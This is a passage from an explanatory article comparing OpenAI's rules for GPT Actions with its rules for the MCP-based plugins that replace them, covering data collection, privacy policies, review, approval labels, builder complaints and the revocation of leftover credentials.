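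An Action's schema was part of the GPT, so only someone who could edit the GPT could change it. With MCP, the tool definitions are on the operator's server, and the restaurant could add an `original_text` field there without changing the plugin. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* describes a safeguard for workspaces. Once an administrator approves a server, ChatGPT keeps a "frozen" copy of its tools and their inputs, and changes don't take effect until an administrator reviews them.

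Full MCP support was available only on Business, Enterprise and Edu plans. Pro subscribers could connect a server only for reading data, so they could have rebuilt `findTables` but not `bookTable`. OpenAI's page doesn't list the cheaper Plus plan, whose subscribers had been able to build Actions. A hobbyist on Plus may therefore have had no private replacement for an Action.

### How the rules for plugins compare

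OpenAI's written rules for plugins are stricter and more specific than its rules for Actions. There is some evidence that it enforces the rules on labelling tools, but little evidence of how it enforces the rules on collecting data.

| | GPTs with Actions | Written rule for listed plugins | Evidence of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | None, API key or OAuth | Clear sign-in that requests only necessary permissions | OpenAI says it rejects plugins if reviewers can't use the demo account |
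| Verification | A billing name or verified domain for the Store | A verified person or organisation | A builder complained about a repeated identity check |
| Privacy policy | A valid URL for each public Action | A policy covering specified topics | Not known |
| Requested data | Only what was reasonably necessary | The minimum needed, with no full chat history | Not known |
| Review | Automatic checks | Possible automated scans or manual review | Builders reported rejections |
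| User approval | Depended on the builder's consequential flag | Accurate labels for each tool | OpenAI calls wrong labels a common cause of rejection |

#### Sign-in and verification

On its page about MCP servers, OpenAI treats authentication as optional and gives detailed instructions only for OAuth. The page doesn't mention API keys shared by all users, so a builder whose Action used one may have had to change the authentication method too. OpenAI also advises builders to make sure their OAuth provider issues refresh tokens.

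Developers who submit a plugin must verify their identity and their connection to any business they represent. The relevant part of OpenAI's *Plugins* doesn't mention DNS records, although OpenAI could check domains at another stage of submission. Tom would learn more about who is responsible for a plugin from a verified identity than from a recently bought domain, but he still wouldn't know whether that person handles data carefully.

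#### Data and privacy policies

The guidelines address the conversation parameters that researchers found in Actions. Developers must not request the full conversation history, raw transcripts or broad fields "just in case". They may include a brief field about what the user wants, but only if it improves the result and collects no more than the task reasonably requires. The restaurant's `original_text` field would break this rule, but a field for dietary needs would probably comply.

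The server also mustn't reconstruct the full chat, for instance from a series of calls.

Some other common practices with Actions would break the rules too:

- Plugins must not collect passwords, API keys or government ID numbers, which rules out a tool that asks users to type their login details into the chat.
- Plugins must not show advertisements. Healthy Chef could therefore not include an advertising service as it did when Wu and colleagues tested it.
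- OpenAI says it can't approve plugins that are mainly unofficial connectors to other services, including software that merely passes requests along. This could affect honest builders who had used relays to make an Action work.

OpenAI tells developers to avoid fields for a city or coordinates and to get the location through ChatGPT instead. OpenAI's own weather tutorial for Actions used latitude and longitude.

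A privacy policy now has to cover the types of personal data collected, the purposes, the recipients, how long the operator keeps the data and any choices users have. Users can read it before they install the plugin. A blank page or a copy of OpenAI's policy would fail this requirement, but OpenAI doesn't describe reviewers comparing the policy with the tool's input fields. OpenAI could have made that comparison with Actions too, since it had the schema and the policy link.

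#### Review and its limits

OpenAI says it "may" scan or manually review a plugin. If OpenAI rejects a plugin because of its server, tools or interface, it tells the developer which checks failed. The developer can fix the problem and resubmit, or appeal by replying to the rejection email. This is more helpful than the removal notices that some GPT builders described.

Although the review can catch a tool that openly requests too much data, it can't establish how long an operator keeps bookings after approval. OpenAI provides warnings and monitoring for organisations that connect their own MCP servers, but makes them responsible for checking that a server is safe and suitable.

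Administrators have more precise controls than the old domain allowlist gave them. They can make a plugin available to only some roles. In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, they can also turn individual tools on or off, so Tom's employer could allow table searches but block bookings. When an administrator refreshes the list of tools, new ones are off by default.

#### When users have to approve a call

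With an Action, the restaurant could use the consequential flag to loosen approval for bookings. In a listed plugin, it must label `bookTable` as a tool that makes changes and justify its labels when it submits the plugin. ChatGPT may then ask for confirmation, depending on the app's permissions and the context, and may block especially risky calls.

The rules are less clear about searches. Developers should label a tool as read-only if it only retrieves data, as `findTables` does. But OpenAI also says that any action sending data outside the "current boundary" needs a write label, so that ChatGPT can ask for confirmation. Its examples are posting messages, sending emails and uploading files. Read literally, this rule covers every call to an outside server, including a search with Tom's remark about chemotherapy in a `notes` field. Developers may well label such a search read-only, and ChatGPT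 might then send the remark without asking.

Plugins also work in voice conversations. When a plugin call needs approval, the user must review it on screen, according to OpenAI's release notes. Builders of Actions had complained about this kind of interruption, but it does let users check the request.

### Builders' complaints about access and review

The move to plugins prompted much discussion on OpenAI's community forum, where a thread titled *OpenAI's Custom GPT -> plugin migration raises access concerns* had 44 replies by 16 October and 112 by 18 November.

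Other thread titles describe specific problems. One builder called a month of migration work a dead end, and another complained that OpenAI asked for a verified identity they had already provided. A third asked OpenAI to clarify the migration path for personal Plus accounts. These complaints don't show how many builders had trouble or whether OpenAI made a mistake in each case.

Stricter review makes things harder for small builders even when it works properly. Someone who had shared an Action with a few friends may not have had the MCP access to rebuild it privately or the time to prepare a public submission.

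### What happens to data and credentials left behind?

Retiring a GPT doesn't delete anything from the API operator's server. The restaurant still has Tom's reservations and any messages it logged, and he would have to ask it to delete them. His conversation with the GPT also stays in ChatGPT unless he deletes it.

Some users may find it harder to work out whom to ask, because links to retired GPTs will lead to an inaccessible page, according to Blanco. Tom knows which restaurant he booked with, but someone who used a recipe GPT might not remember, or might never have noticed, that it contained an advertising service. It would help to have noted the operator's name and privacy policy before the GPT was retired.

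Credentials can also remain valid after a GPT is retired. On its page about configuring Actions, OpenAI gives the retirement dates but doesn't say whether or when it will delete stored API keys, client secrets and users' tokens. Tom's access token soon expires, but his refresh token could work for much longer, and the API key works until the restaurant cancels it. An endpoint with no authentication stays open as long as the server runs.

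Retiring a GPT doesn't affect copies of tokens and keys held outside OpenAI, which may be a bigger worry than the tokens OpenAI holds. A builder who ran sign-ins through a relay could still have users' tokens in the relay's logs, and somebody could have copied a key from a GPT's instructions years earlier.

The API operator can deal with most of this by cancelling the old key, revoking tokens issued to the GPT and removing its OAuth registration, including any wildcard callback address. It can also shut down endpoints it no longer needs. If the restaurant keeps its API behind a new MCP server, that server needs a new key, because cancelling the old one would otherwise break the plugin. Users can revoke access themselves if the service lists connected applications in their account settings.
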